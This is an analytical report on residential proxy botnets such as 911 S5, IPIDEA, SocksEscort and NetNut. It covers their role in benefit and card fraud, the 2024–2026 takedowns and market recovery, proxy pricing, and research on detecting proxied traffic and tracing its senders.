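Police arrested Wang at his home in Singapore on 24 May 2024. Agents and officers from the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany took part in the operation, according to the US Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. They seized 23 domains, more than 70 servers and about $30 million in assets. On 28 May, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Wang, two associates and three companies. The Record's *Botnet down and administrator arrested in 911 S5 case, FBI says* identifies the companies as Thai.

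Wang faces up to 65 years in prison on four charges of computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, but he has not stood trial. He did not consent to extradition, according to the Singapore High Court's *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026). In February 2025, he asked a magistrate to rule that police had unlawfully seized 12 of his belongings, including phones, bank cards and a laptop. The magistrate refused, and the High Court rejected his challenge to her decision.

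Wang lost again on 9 July 2026 in the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court. In *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026), published on 4 August, the judges explained that the magistrate had never had the power to review the police's conduct. Lum (2026) reported that month, in *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*, that Wang was still in custody, waiting for the hearing that will decide whether Singapore can send him to the United States. The rulings so far concern the seized belongings and access to documents, not whether the American allegations are true.

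### The Justice Department's figures

| Figure | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 19 million | IP addresses worldwide, 2014 to July 2022 | Allegation |
| 613,841 | IP addresses in the United States | Allegation |
| About $99 million | Wang's income from sales, 2018 to July 2022 | Allegation |
| 560,529 | Unemployment claims sent from the network's addresses | Government estimate |
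| More than $5.9 billion | Losses on those claims | Government figure, untested in court |
| More than 47,000 | Applications for federal disaster loans sent from the network's addresses | Government estimate |

The 19 million figure refers to IP addresses. The number of computers was certainly much smaller, although Krebs on Security's 2024 report gives the figure as "19 million individual computers". Prosecutors allege that 911 S5 offered at least 200,000 addresses at any given time, which is close to Spur's count.

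The American share also depends on the method of counting. It is about 3% of the 19 million IP addresses but about a fifth of the connections that Spur found for rent in July 2022. This may be partly because home IP addresses change less often in the United States than in some other countries, as the Torpig count suggested, so an American computer adds fewer addresses to a running total.

The fraud losses, which average about $10,560 per claim, are harder to assess. In the indictment, prosecutors presented the $5.9 billion as part of an evaluation of "suspected loss", but the department called it a "confirmed fraudulent loss" in its press release a year later. It did not explain in either document how investigators separated claims that customers sent through a proxy from claims that the households filed themselves. An earlier takedown would not have saved the full $5.9 billion, since at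 least some of the fraudsters could have used another service.

Dividing $99 million in revenue by 19 million addresses gives roughly $5 per address. This is only a rough guide because the addresses go back to 2014 but the revenue only to 2018, and because one computer could account for many addresses. Customers paid much less than $5 for a proxy. At 19 cents per proxy, 911 would have had to sell an average address about 28 times to earn that revenue.

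Dividing the $99 million by the number of addresses on offer at one time gives a better idea of what a working connection was worth. Over about four and a half years, it comes to $22 million a year, or $110 a year for each of 200,000 connections. That is about 30 cents a day, which 911 could earn by selling each connection once or twice a day. The true average may be lower because 200,000 is a minimum, but either way 911 made millions of dollars a year while earning little from each hijacked computer.

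### Why benefit fraud needed a nearby address

People who claim unemployment benefits in Ohio normally apply from a home in or near the state. A claim from a foreign or data-centre IP address looks suspicious even if the personal details on the form are correct, as do hundreds of claims from the same address. 911 S5 let a fraudster with a list of stolen identities choose a connection in each victim's city or zip code, so each claim appeared to come from a different local household.

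This explanation is partly an inference from bank and card fraud, because prosecutors don't describe the checks that benefit agencies used. Krebs on Security describes a nearby address as the "last mile" of bank and card fraud. The indictment also alleges that customers used the service to get past financial fraud detection systems.

However, a local address removes only one reason for suspicion. American investigators first focused on 911 S5 after criminals in Ghana and the United States used it and stolen cards to order goods from an online store for the US military. They placed about 2,525 orders worth $5.5 million, but card companies' fraud detection and federal investigators stopped most of them, and the loss was about $254,000. The checks on benefit claims were apparently weaker, or at least relied more on information the fraudsters already had.

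### Where the customers went in 2022

When 911 closed, no similar service could take all its customers. Krebs on Security's *No SOCKS, No Shoes, No Malware Proxy Services!* (2022) reported that SocksEscort, one of the remaining malware-based services, had about 14,000 computers for rent, while 911 had recently had more than 200,000 addresses. SocksEscort stopped accepting new customers for several months, and preserving bandwidth was one of its main concerns, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Users of criminal forums generally agreed that nothing matched 911's scale and usefulness.

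Other customers looked at commercial proxy services. Proxyway's *911 Proxy Service Shuts Down, Users Scramble for Alternatives* (2022) reported 150% to 200% more visitors to its pages about these services in the week after the closure. Proxyway recommends proxy providers to its readers, so it has a reason to present the market as busy, and its visitor figures don't show how many people bought a service.

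The shortage didn't last long. Two months after the closure, *Big Socks to Fill* (Kilmer, 2022) described a new service, PIA S5 Proxy, that advertised directly to former 911 customers. Its program looked much like 911's and let customers choose individual addresses by location and internet provider. It charged roughly the same prices and didn't check customers' identities. Its addresses came from IPIDEA, the network that Google disrupted in January 2026. IPIDEA got some of its devices through free VPN apps for phones and had more than 2.2 million active addresses. Kilmer considered the replacement at least three times as large as 911 had ever been.

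Another possible replacement charged by the gigabyte instead of a flat daily rate for each address, and Kilmer said that charging this way could become very expensive. Customers who moved a lot of data could therefore have paid more after the closure, while those who needed only a few addresses for short sessions could have found a price close to the old one.

This is reasonable evidence that supply recovered within about two months, but it doesn't show how many customers moved or whether fraud fell in the meantime. Kilmer's firm sells proxy detection and benefits from the impression that the threat is growing. Kilmer had predicted in July that the replacements would be easier to monitor because 911 had "some very clean IP addresses", meaning addresses with good reputations. If the replacements' addresses were less clean, customers may have received a worse service even where the price stayed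 the same.

### Why security updates would not have stopped it

Owners downloaded and ran the free VPNs themselves, so the programs didn't need a security flaw in Windows. A fully updated computer could join the network as easily as an outdated one. A more secure router would have made little difference, because the computer contacted the operators' servers from inside the home.

In one example from the indictment, prosecutors allege that MaskVPN infected a Lenovo laptop in Frisco, Texas, in March 2021 without the owner's knowledge. The next month, someone who had paid 911 in Bitcoin connected five times through an IP address associated with that laptop. In the federal court district that includes Frisco, prosecutors count about 346 known infected computers between April 2020 and July 2022, and attribute all the infections to downloads of Wang's VPN programs.

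Hardening, or making equipment harder to take over, might still have prevented some of the other infections. The pay-per-install scheme that Krebs on Security found was aimed partly at people who already controlled large numbers of hacked computers. If they had broken into those computers through old security flaws, updates could have kept out both them and 911's software. There are no figures for how much of the network came this way.

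Antivirus software was a more direct obstacle. Wang allegedly hired a specialist in about 2019 to disguise the malware, and from 2020 he moved away from ProxyGate because antivirus programs detected it too often. But he had MaskVPN and DewVPN to replace it, and the network ran for two more years. Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security wrote in reply to a reader that security companies seemed to have labeled 911's software "potentially unwanted" rather than malware, partly because proxy companies often sue over the malware label. A clear warning when the owner clicked "install" might have protected more of these computers than another Windows update.

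## Do takedowns shrink the supply or raise the price?

A takedown can empty a residential proxy service within days, but most of the connections the service sold tend to stay on sale elsewhere. The recovery after 911 S5 closed in 2022 suggested this, though the evidence came largely from one firm. The 2026 actions against IPIDEA in January, SocksEscort in March and NetNut in July are closer to experiments, because they suddenly removed a large supply for reasons unrelated to demand, and several companies were by then counting exit nodes every day or even every hour. If connections had become scarce, prices should have risen.

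### IPIDEA lost its brands and kept most of its devices

The Hacker News lists 13 proxy and VPN brands that IPIDEA controlled and says it advertised a supply of more than 6.1 million addresses a day. Like Popa, IPIDEA's software used fixed domains to direct devices to working servers. Google found about 7,400 of these servers. In late January, Google took legal action against dozens of domains, and Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, began removing apps with IPIDEA's code from certified devices. *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026) quotes Google's view that it had "seriously impacted" the network and its warning that proxy providers overlap a great deal.

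Two of the brands lost 99.9% of their active addresses almost at once, according to IPinfo data that iTnews published. But their servers kept running, and direct connections to the servers' IP addresses still worked. Seizing a domain stops devices and customers from looking up where a server is, but it doesn't switch off the server or remove anything from a television box.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from Lumen, an American telecoms company that can see botnets' control traffic on its network. Lumen helped with several of these takedowns and sells protection against proxy traffic. It found that IPIDEA was working again within hours, but with about 33% less traffic and 25% fewer victims. These losses lasted for months. The operator was testing new control servers in late March and had moved most devices to them by mid-May. In early July the network passed its old size,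 with close to ten million addresses a day.

Lumen's figures for the first drop are hard to reconcile. Ten million addresses is "roughly six million more" than the network had right after the takedown, which implies a low of about four million. If that was a 25% fall, the network started with only about 5.3 million addresses, and ten million would be nearly double its old size. But CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* reports that Lumen's researchers also said IPIDEA came back within hours at nearly half strength. One reconstruction that fits these figures is that the network started with eight or nine million addresses, fell by about half, soon regained some of them and then stayed a quarter below its old size. However, Santos's count for the same network peaked at only 2.8 million exit nodes.

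On any of these readings, Google took a substantial part of a very large network out of use for about five months. The source of the ten million is less clear. Some may be newly infected homes, and others may be homes that a rival botnet already controlled, since Lumen often finds several proxy programs on one device.

### SocksEscort: 369,000 addresses and 8,000 routers

SocksEscort was far smaller and sold access to hacked routers. It had offered about 369,000 different IP addresses since the summer of 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware and Defrauded Thousands*. In February 2026, its application listed about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States. Routers changing IP addresses could account for much of this 46-fold gap, though some news reports described the 369,000 addresses as 369,000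 victims.

In March, police took down 34 domains and 23 servers used by SocksEscort in seven countries, and American officials froze $3.5 million in cryptocurrency, according to CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort*. Customers had paid about $5.8 million through the service's payment platform. That is roughly $16 for each of the 369,000 addresses, about three times the 911 S5 figure. Risky Bulletin's *Another residential proxy provider falls as authorities continue crackdowns* reports prices from $15 a month for 30 proxies to $200 for 500, or 40 to 50 cents each. At those rates, SocksEscort would have needed to sell each address 30 to 40 times on average to take in $5.8 million.

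Revenue per working connection is a more useful figure. If the $5.8 million came in over the same five and a half years, SocksEscort earned about $1.05 million a year. That is about $130 a year for each of 8,000 routers, or $75 for each of the 14,000 devices that Krebs on Security reported in 2022. The 911 S5 estimate of $110 falls between the two, so a hijacked connection sold this way may earn its operator about $100 a year.

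There seems to be no published count of the network after March, so the takedown's effect is unknown. The same is true of the May 2025 action against two related services, Anyproxy and 5socks. Their operators claimed more than 7,000 proxies a day, but Lumen could see only about 1,000 infected devices a week (*Classic Rock*, 2025). Lumen blocked traffic to the control servers across its own network but published no measurement of the result, so neither case shows whether takedowns cause lasting disruption.

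### NetNut went dark in 60 hours

NetNut is the best measured of the three. Google (2026) estimated that the network had at least two million devices. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of its domains, and Google disabled the accounts the operators used to control devices. Google also used Play Protect to disable apps containing NetNut's code.

For *Measuring the NetNut takedown*, Layer3 Intel had been sending about two million requests an hour through the network and recording the addresses they came out of. Before the seizure, it saw about 1.2 million distinct addresses an hour and 33 million over 30 days. The hourly count fell below half its usual level by the morning after the seizure, and by 5 July it was down 99.92%. NetNut had outages in June too, one of which roughly halved its capacity overnight, but it recovered from each within hours. Layer3 Intel thinks the collapse was gradual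 because suppliers disconnected in stages.

The takedown also badly hurt Alarum Technologies, the company behind the service. Its share price fell by about 67% in a week, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Later in July, Alarum said that it still didn't know the exact cause of the disruption, had cut a third of its staff and was considering whether to restore service. As a listed company, it has to answer to employees and shareholders, and it promised to cooperate with investigators. IPIDEA's operator is in China, where American authorities have much less influence, which may partly explain why it could rebuild.

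Layer3 Intel then checked whether NetNut's 33 million addresses appeared on other proxy networks in the following 14 days, and about half did. Household addresses are constantly reassigned, so that figure needs a baseline. To get one, the researchers repeated the test with a cut-off date in early June, a month before the shutdown.

| Last seen on NetNut before the cut-off | Found on other networks, June | Found on other networks, after the takedown |
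|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days | 86.29% | 78.81% |
| 3–6 days | 62.63% | 60.38% |
| 7–13 days | 49.28% | 46.49% |
| 14–30 days | 37.06% | 35.22% |

In June, while NetNut was operating normally, 86% of the addresses it had just used also appeared on rival networks. The 79% found there after the takedown had therefore probably not moved from one seller to another, because other companies could already sell access through most of those addresses.

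Layer3 Intel estimates that the takedown removed 1.06 million addresses from the wider market, about 3% of those NetNut had used in its last month. The estimate is the difference between the 17.96 million NetNut addresses that would have reappeared at the June rates and the 16.90 million that did.

Cassar, a co-founder of the security firm Peakhour, considers this estimate useful but rough. An address that appears on two networks may belong to one device, to two devices in the same home or to two different households at different times. The researchers used only one comparison date and published no margin of error, so an unusual week in June could have shifted the result. These objections weaken the figure of 1.06 million much more than the general pattern. NetNut's addresses reappeared at nearly the usual rate in all four age groups, which is evidence against the view that most of its supply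 left the market.

### How a damaged operator restocks

After the action against IPIDEA, Google saw proxy operators that had lost their own devices buy capacity from competitors, effectively becoming resellers. Their customers can keep the same accounts and software, and only the source of the exit nodes changes.

ASOCKS is the clearest example of a proxy service that survived the loss of its botnet. Dutch police, who disrupted the service, spoke of 17 million addresses, while Lumen's counts averaged between 100,000 and 200,000. The operators had not rebuilt the botnet when Lumen published its findings in July, so the takedown succeeded in that sense. But the police had left the service's reselling agreements alone. Its servers immediately began sending large amounts of traffic to the gateways of two other proxy services, and ASOCKS had almost no downtime.

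NSOCKS took longer to recover after Lumen disrupted both the service and Ngioweb, the botnet that supplied it, in 2024. It struggled for the next six months, but during that time it began reselling connections from NetNut and IPIDEA, and soon it listed more proxies than before the disruption. NSOCKS warned customers on its site that the new type of proxy might be of "worse quality", so these proxies may have been less useful to someone trying to look like an ordinary household.

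Operators resell other networks' devices even when no takedown has hit their own. Lumen says this is how a company with 500,000 devices of its own can offer five million. But an operator makes more profit on its own devices, so it has a reason to rebuild after a takedown. Ngioweb is running again. Popa, the botnet behind NetNut, had already recovered once. Google and its partners took out most of its control domains in July 2025 during their action against Badbox 2.0, and several dozen new ones appeared immediately, according to Qurium's findings reported by Krebs on Security (2026). A year later, Lumen was counting nearly 1.5 million Popa addresses a day.

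### One pool under many brands

The residential proxy market looks more competitive than it is. Proxyway counted more than 250 active proxy sellers in 2025, and its *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026) found at least 56 newcomers since. The report estimates that only 10 to 15 companies have their own residential networks, and that half of those networks overlap because they share suppliers. According to IPinfo, about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appear in services that present themselves as its competitors.

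If three brands each advertise a million homes, and the same 800,000 homes are in all three pools, the advertised total is three million but the real total is 1.4 million (800,000 + 3 × 200,000). Closing one brand removes the 200,000 homes that only it could reach, which is 14% of the supply rather than a third. If investigators instead cut off the supplier of the shared 800,000, each brand loses 80% of its homes on the same day, and none can replace them by buying from the other two.

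Lumen's data shows signs of such shared losses. Popa's population fell by around 15% when Google disrupted IPIDEA, and it never fully recovered. Jaguar, a Chinese-run botnet, shrank between February and May, probably because the disruption also affected the distribution of its malware. Kookeey, another large Chinese service, lost nothing. The disruption therefore affected some, but not all, of the operators that Google had not named as targets.

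Shared addresses don't prove shared suppliers. Layer3 Intel could still reach 28% of NetNut's last month of addresses through Bright Data alone, and it treats this as evidence against Bright Data's claims about consent. But Cassar points out that an IP address doesn't show who agreed to what, and that devices in the same home usually share one.

Google and Lumen both conclude that they need to act against several connected operators at once. None of the takedowns up to July did so on a large scale. The November action against XCPE came closer, since Google also targeted the control domains of the botnet's affiliates, but it is too recent to judge.

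### What happened to prices?

There is no good series of residential proxy prices around any of these takedowns. The best evidence is Proxyway's annual survey, which collected most of its data in March and April 2026, after the IPIDEA action and before the one against NetNut. The median price for a customer buying 5 GB was $3.75 per gigabyte. A year earlier it was about $4, according to Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide*, which repeats Proxyway's older figures. The set of sellers changed between the surveys, which may alone explain the small fall.

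Three larger sellers charged between 25% and 70% more for 5 GB than a year before, mainly because they had withdrawn or reduced long-running discounts. Webshare, which caters to smaller customers, charged 42% less. Residential proxy prices had previously fallen by as much as 75% between 2023 and 2025.

The yearly comparison includes about ten months before Google acted, so it is weak evidence that Google caused the price increases. Proxyway describes very strong demand from AI companies over the same period. It also reports that finding devices has become harder since Google tightened its rules for Android apps, so pressure on supply may have contributed too.

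Ben Brundage of Synthient had told iTnews that botnets such as IPIDEA were largely responsible for falling prices, so prices should have risen after Google damaged IPIDEA, the biggest of them. Sellers of botnet connections should have been affected most. In spring 2026 they often charged less than 50 cents per gigabyte, a small fraction of what the established companies charged, and the cheapest charged 15 cents. Without comparable prices from December, nobody can tell whether their prices had risen.

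Former IPIDEA customers could also switch to NetNut. Brundage told Krebs on Security that NetNut gained many users after January and was comparable to IPIDEA in size, quality and price per gigabyte. Customers who switched may have spent an afternoon changing settings and paid nothing extra.

There is less evidence for the period after NetNut. Karatas's *Proxy Cost Calculator*, updated on 9 October, lists two budget sellers at $1.00 and $3.25 per gigabyte, the same prices as in Proxyway's spring table. These list prices rule out a sharp increase at those two companies, but two sellers are too few to show much about the rest of the market.

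A useful price series would record the same purchase from the same sellers every week, for at least three months before and after a takedown. It would have to include the grey market and use the price after discounts, because sellers can raise prices by cancelling a coupon. It should also track data-centre proxies, which don't rely on hijacked home devices. If residential and data-centre proxies became more expensive together, the cause would probably be higher demand.

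The real price of proxy traffic depends on how much of it is usable. At an advertised 50 cents per gigabyte, a customer who can use four fifths of the traffic pays 62.5 cents per useful gigabyte. If only two fifths is usable, that doubles to $1.25, though the advertised price hasn't changed. Proxyway's tests found no drop that large among the established companies. Their median connection success rate was 99.28% in spring, 0.28 percentage points lower than the year before. But the tests used a small page that doesn't block anyone, so they can't show whether a bank or a shop would have accepted the addresses.

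### What scarcity and recovery would each look like

If takedowns removed capacity for good, the cheapest botnet connections should become permanently more expensive, and sellers should turn customers away. SocksEscort turned customers away for several months after 911 S5 closed. If damaged operators can restock from rivals, any price increase should be small and fade within weeks or months. IPIDEA's return and the NetNut address counts both suggest that supply recovers, and the few available prices are consistent with this.

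Replacing lost connections still costs money, but the operator may absorb that cost instead of passing it on to customers. In a hypothetical case, an operator spends 10 cents per gigabyte on its own devices and sells at 50 cents. After a takedown, it has to buy from a competitor at 35 cents. If it keeps its price at 50 cents to hold on to its customers, its margin falls from 40 cents to 15, but the loss would not appear in a price survey. Repeated takedowns could eventually raise prices for customers by leaving more operators competing for fewer connections, which would push up the wholesale price until operators had to pass on the increase.

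Surviving operators also learn from takedowns what to protect. About a month after the IPIDEA action, the operators of a botnet called G3Proxy moved all their control servers to China. Most had been in the United States. Lumen thinks the operators were trying to avoid a similar takedown. A move like this is a one-time expense that makes every later seizure harder.

A price increase alone would not show that takedowns had reduced supply. A loss of supply should raise prices and reduce the amount of traffic sold, while growing demand should raise both. Most of the companies in Proxyway's survey reported strong growth in 2025, so rising demand could explain the higher prices at the large brands at least as well as a shortage of home connections.

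## Can proxied traffic be recognised, and can its sender be traced?

A website can often recognise a proxied connection by itself in a fraction of a second, from the visitor's address, behaviour or timing. Finding the proxy customer behind the connection usually takes records from several companies, often in different countries, and the most useful records belong to the proxy operator. A bank can stop a suspicious login without knowing who is behind it, but the police need to identify that person.

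### Lists of known proxy addresses

The easiest check is to look up a visitor's IP address on a list of known proxy and VPN addresses. Firms can compile such a list much as researchers count exit nodes, by sending requests through a service to their own server and recording the addresses the requests arrive from. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed describe how Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, collects VPN addresses this way. IPinfo says it continuously monitors more than 110 proxy networks.

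These lists go out of date quickly. Before the NetNut takedown, Layer3 Intel saw more than 25 times as many of the network's addresses in a month as in a typical hour. So at any moment, most entries on a list of a month's addresses would have been homes that weren't relaying anything for NetNut. A list limited to the past hour would be more accurate but would miss every home that joined after it was compiled.

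Even an up-to-date list of proxy addresses can't distinguish a stranger's traffic from the household's, because both come from the same address. IST's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary by a policy institute, points out that a device may relay a stranger's request and soon afterwards carry the household's own browsing.

### The SentiLink test

SentiLink, an American company that sells fraud detection, bought residential proxies on the open market and checked whether standard tools would flag them. None did, according to the summary in *The AI Boom Is Helping Identity Thieves Look Like Neighbors* (Helm, 2026), but the body of the article claims only that "some" of the proxies on sale were missing from common lists.

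The article doesn't say how many proxies SentiLink bought, who sold them or which tools it tested. If SentiLink bought only five, a tool that normally catches 45% of proxies would still miss all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). SentiLink also benefits commercially if people think competing tools don't work. The test is fair evidence that someone can buy proxies that the usual lists don't cover, but it doesn't show how often the lists fail.

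Some of the gaps were deliberate. Helm explains that older detection models flagged only the riskiest proxy providers and let through several large, mainstream ones whose traffic contained a fairly small share of fraud. A fraudster using one of these providers could therefore pass without needing an address that was new to the lists.

### Behaviour that gives a proxy away

SentiLink ran the test after two attacks in spring 2026. Fraudsters had used software to submit credit or account applications in the names of thousands of identity theft victims, each from an IP address within a few miles of the victim's home and often on the victim's own internet provider. If an application failed, the software tried the same identity again from another nearby IP address. Many applications also included a phone number that had belonged to the victim years earlier and that the fraudsters now controlled.

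The nearby IP addresses probably helped the fraudulent applications get lower risk scores. In SentiLink's sample of such applications, the average score was under 200 when the IP address was within a kilometre of the applicant's home and nearly 400 when it was more than 100 kilometres away. SentiLink chose these applications because its system had scored them too low, so the effect may be smaller among applications in general.

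The attacks were noticeable mainly because of their volume. The share of applications that SentiLink flagged as high-risk rose from about a third to roughly 80% within days. If the rate among ordinary applications stayed at a third, the attack must have accounted for at least 70% of all applications. SentiLink says it caught most of the fraudulent ones, but enough got through to worry it.

Other behavioural signals also depend on comparing several visits, so a website has very little to compare when someone visits only once. The security company ShieldLabs lists rapid changes of address, many accounts behind one home connection and a device that stays the same while its address changes. None of these proves that a visitor is using a proxy, because a student house may have many accounts behind one connection and a phone changes address whenever its owner leaves home.

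### Two round trips

Timing can reveal a proxy on the first visit. When a browser connects to a secure website, it first sets up a basic connection with the website's server, using a protocol called TCP, and then sets up encryption, using a protocol called TLS. During each step, the server sends a message and waits for a reply. In a direct visit, the same machine replies both times, so the two waits are about equal.

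With a residential proxy, the basic connection ends at the home device, so the device answers the first message itself. But the encrypted session ends at the customer's machine, so the device has to forward the second message through the gateway to the customer, and the reply comes back the same way.

Suppose the customer in Lisbon is again visiting a shop through a house in Ohio. The shop's server waits 20 milliseconds for the first reply, which is reasonable for a nearby house, but 180 milliseconds for the second. The 160-millisecond gap suggests that whoever holds the encryption keys is much further away than the house. If the family visited the shop themselves, both waits would be close to 20 milliseconds.

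In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this method over 110 days in 2022. They rented 22 machines around the world and had them contact one another, both directly and through four commercial proxy services, which produced 92.7 million usable connections. The gap was at most 20 milliseconds for 97% of direct connections. They classified any connection with a gap above 50 milliseconds as proxied. This rule was right 99.01% of the time, wrongly flagging 0.04% of direct connections and missing 1.93% of proxied ones.

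The method missed only 0.78% of proxied connections when the researchers looked at machines in places where a service had many of its exit nodes. They wanted to check whether it fails when the customer, the home device and the website are all close together. It presumably still worked because the traffic had to detour through the operator's own servers. The method also works before the website has sent any content.

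### When an honest visitor looks like a proxy

The machines in the 2022 experiment were in data centres with fast connections and ran simple scripts instead of web browsers. *The Impact of the Client Environment on Residential IP Proxies Detection* (Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, 2023) tested the method with an ordinary computer and phone in France. Each setup made 20 visits to a server in the United Arab Emirates.

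| How the visitor connected | Typical gap in milliseconds (median) |
|---|---|
| Phone on home Wi-Fi | 10.5 |
| Computer on home Wi-Fi | 28 |
| Phone on 4G | 51.5 |
| Computer using the phone's 4G connection | 117 |
| Computer on home Wi-Fi with a commercial VPN | 127 |
| Computer on home Wi-Fi with Tor, an anonymity network | 278 |

The gap stayed under the 50-millisecond limit on home Wi-Fi but not on 4G. The researchers suspect that the mobile operator splits the basic connection at its antenna, which would improve performance but create the same kind of gap as a proxy. The method also flagged the VPN, contrary to the 2022 paper's claim that VPN connections would pass. A large gap therefore shows at most that something stands between the visitor and the website, possibly a privacy tool the visitor chose.

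Chiapponi and colleagues also looked at a week of traffic to eight real websites that used the method. They assumed that anyone who completed a purchase was a genuine customer, so they counted each buyer with a gap above 50 milliseconds as a false alarm. The median gap among false alarms on mobile networks was 88.5 milliseconds, so raising the limit to that level would clear half of them. Judging by the 2022 data, it would also increase the share of missed proxies from 1.93% to 3.43%, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a shop with many mobile customers.

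The assumption about purchases is questionable, though, because ticket touts also buy through proxies. A few of these "false alarms" may have been correct.

### What later work changed

*CalcuLatency*, by Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, recommends timing measurements as a first step in labelling proxies because they need few resources, but newer research suggests that they should not be the only step. *Beyond RTT*, by Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026), uses 15 months of traffic from EarnApp, Bright Data's paid-sharing app, including more than 110,000 proxied connections. Detection based on the two round trips caught 99% of these connections under normal conditions, but 8% when the researchers simulated an operator that disguised its timing.

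Chiapponi and colleagues thought such a countermeasure impractical in 2022, because proxy operators don't fully control the devices they use. The later experiment suggests they were too optimistic. But it was a simulation, and Ali and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed proxy operators using such sophisticated evasion, perhaps because few internet providers try to detect them. The 99% figure describes today's operators better than the 8% does, though it could quickly become outdated if websites began to rely on this kind of detection.

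Ali and colleagues then built a detector that websites could run, using 83 measurements of a connection's first packets instead of a single gap. It caught about 98% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. They did not test it against disguised traffic, but they expect that timing changes would weaken it too. All the traffic came from emulated phones that visited websites automatically, so traffic from real households may look different.

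### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

As with scanning an app store for proxy SDKs, a detector's reliability depends on how common proxies are. Suppose a website receives 10,000 sign-ups, 100 of them through a proxy. Its detector catches 95% of proxied connections and wrongly flags 1% of direct ones.

If a website receives 10,000 sign-ups, 100 of them proxied, a detector that catches 95% of proxied sign-ups and wrongly flags 1% of direct ones will flag 95 proxied sign-ups and 99 direct ones. Only about 49% of those flags are correct, so rejecting everyone flagged would turn away more ordinary people than proxy users. If 10% of sign-ups were proxied, 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

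The false-alarm rate matters most when proxies are rare. Lowering it from 1% to 0.2% would make about 83% of the alarms in the first example correct. In Ali and colleagues' data, the share of correct alarms fell from 96% with five proxied connections for every 100 direct ones to 71% with one for every 200. The second test contained only ten proxied connections and four false alarms, so one more false alarm would have reduced the result to 67%.

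A correct flag also doesn't mean that the visitor is a criminal. If half of the 95 proxy users were comparing prices or protecting their privacy, only about a quarter of the 194 people flagged would be doing anything wrong. Websites can ask flagged visitors for another form of proof instead of refusing them. Providing it takes an honest visitor some time, while a fraudster may not be able to provide it at all.

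### What an internet provider can see

A household's internet provider can recognise an exit node more easily than a website can, because it sees both the traffic to the gateway and the traffic to other sites. The gateway connection stands out because it lasts a long time and carries a lot of uploaded data, whereas most homes mainly download. Ali and colleagues identified 98% of these connections and wrongly flagged 0.01% of others. Disguising the timing of the traffic barely affected the result, because the exit node still has to upload websites' replies to the gateway.

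It is harder to tell which of the household's other connections belong to strangers. Relayed data that arrives from a website should leave for the gateway soon afterwards in similar amounts, so the researchers trained a model to look for this pattern. The model found 99.6% of relayed connections in normal traffic, but only 63% against one combination of disguises.

An internet provider could use such a system to warn customers, but Ali and colleagues note that it can't distinguish a willing participant from someone whose device was hijacked. They tested it only on EarnApp, though other services use the same basic design. Customers may object to having their traffic analysed this closely, even if the provider can't read the contents.

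### Who pays for a flagged address

A home's residents are the people most likely to notice that its IP address is on a list. Google warns that owners of hijacked devices may have their own traffic flagged as suspicious or blocked. A family might constantly have to solve puzzles to prove they are human, or have an online order declined, without ever learning that the television box is responsible. Replacing the box may not fix the problem immediately, because the IP address can stay on a list after the proxy traffic stops.

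Blocking an address can harm many more people when an internet provider puts hundreds of customers behind it, a practice called carrier-grade NAT. If 500 phones share a public address and one runs a proxy SDK, a website that blocks the address also shuts out the other 499. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* found that fewer than 2% of active addresses carried more than 40% of the traffic on the older IPv4 system, and that heavily shared addresses accounted for a growing share between January 2024 and October 2025.

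Giotsas and Fayed found that websites protected by Cloudflare were three times as likely to limit the number of requests from carrier-shared addresses as from others. Yet bots made up an average of 7% of the requests from shared addresses and 13.1% of the rest. The websites were apparently reacting to the volume of traffic, which is high when hundreds of people use one address.

This burden falls unevenly because North American and European organisations received most of the large blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, so providers in Africa and South Asia have to share theirs among more customers. A strict blocking rule written for American broadband could therefore exclude many people in countries where hardly anyone has their own address.

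### Who holds which record

Suppose someone uses the internet connection of the house in Ohio to open a fraudulent account. To find that person, an investigator has to work backwards from the website, and each party along the way holds a different record.

| Holder | Useful record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Time of the visit, household address, details the visitor entered | The details may belong to a victim |
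| Internet provider | Which subscriber had the address at that time | The provider may have deleted the record, or many customers may share the address |
| Householder | The device and the software on it | The device probably has no history of what it relayed |
| Proxy operator, at the gateway | Which account used which exit node, and where its traffic came from | The operator may keep few records or refuse to cooperate |
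| Reseller | The customer's account and contact details | The reseller may never have checked them |
| Payment company | Who paid, when and how much | The payer may not be the user |

The first half of this trail is fairly reliable. With a court order, the police can usually get a subscriber's name from an internet provider in their own country. This is harder when a carrier shares one address among several customers, because the provider also needs the exact time and the port number, which distinguishes one customer's connections from another's. Many websites don't record the port number.

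Tracing the traffic then leads to a householder who probably did nothing wrong. Their device is still worth examining, as in Telekom Security's Zyxel case, because its software may show which gateway it connects to.

### Where the trail breaks

The most serious gap in tracing a sender is usually at the gateway. Only the proxy operator can directly connect a customer's account to a particular visit, and some operators advertise that they won't help. Lumen quotes one criminal service, Doppelganger, telling customers, "We do not require registration and do not monitor your actions." That is a sales claim, and an operator may keep more records than it admits. An operator that charges by the gigabyte has to count each account's traffic, though it doesn't necessarily record where the traffic went.

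Resellers also make senders harder to trace. Google has high confidence that many popular proxy brands are selling NetNut's network under their own names. The network's operator may know only which reseller a request came from, while the reseller knows the customer but may not know which home the request went through. An investigator needs records from both, covering overlapping periods. Google told The Hacker News (2026) that "intentionally murky ownership structures" and reseller agreements make it hard to verify what proxy companies say about themselves, so even finding the right company to ask can take months.

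If the customer reached the gateway through another proxy or a VPN, the investigator has to start again with the company that runs it, which may be in a country that doesn't cooperate.

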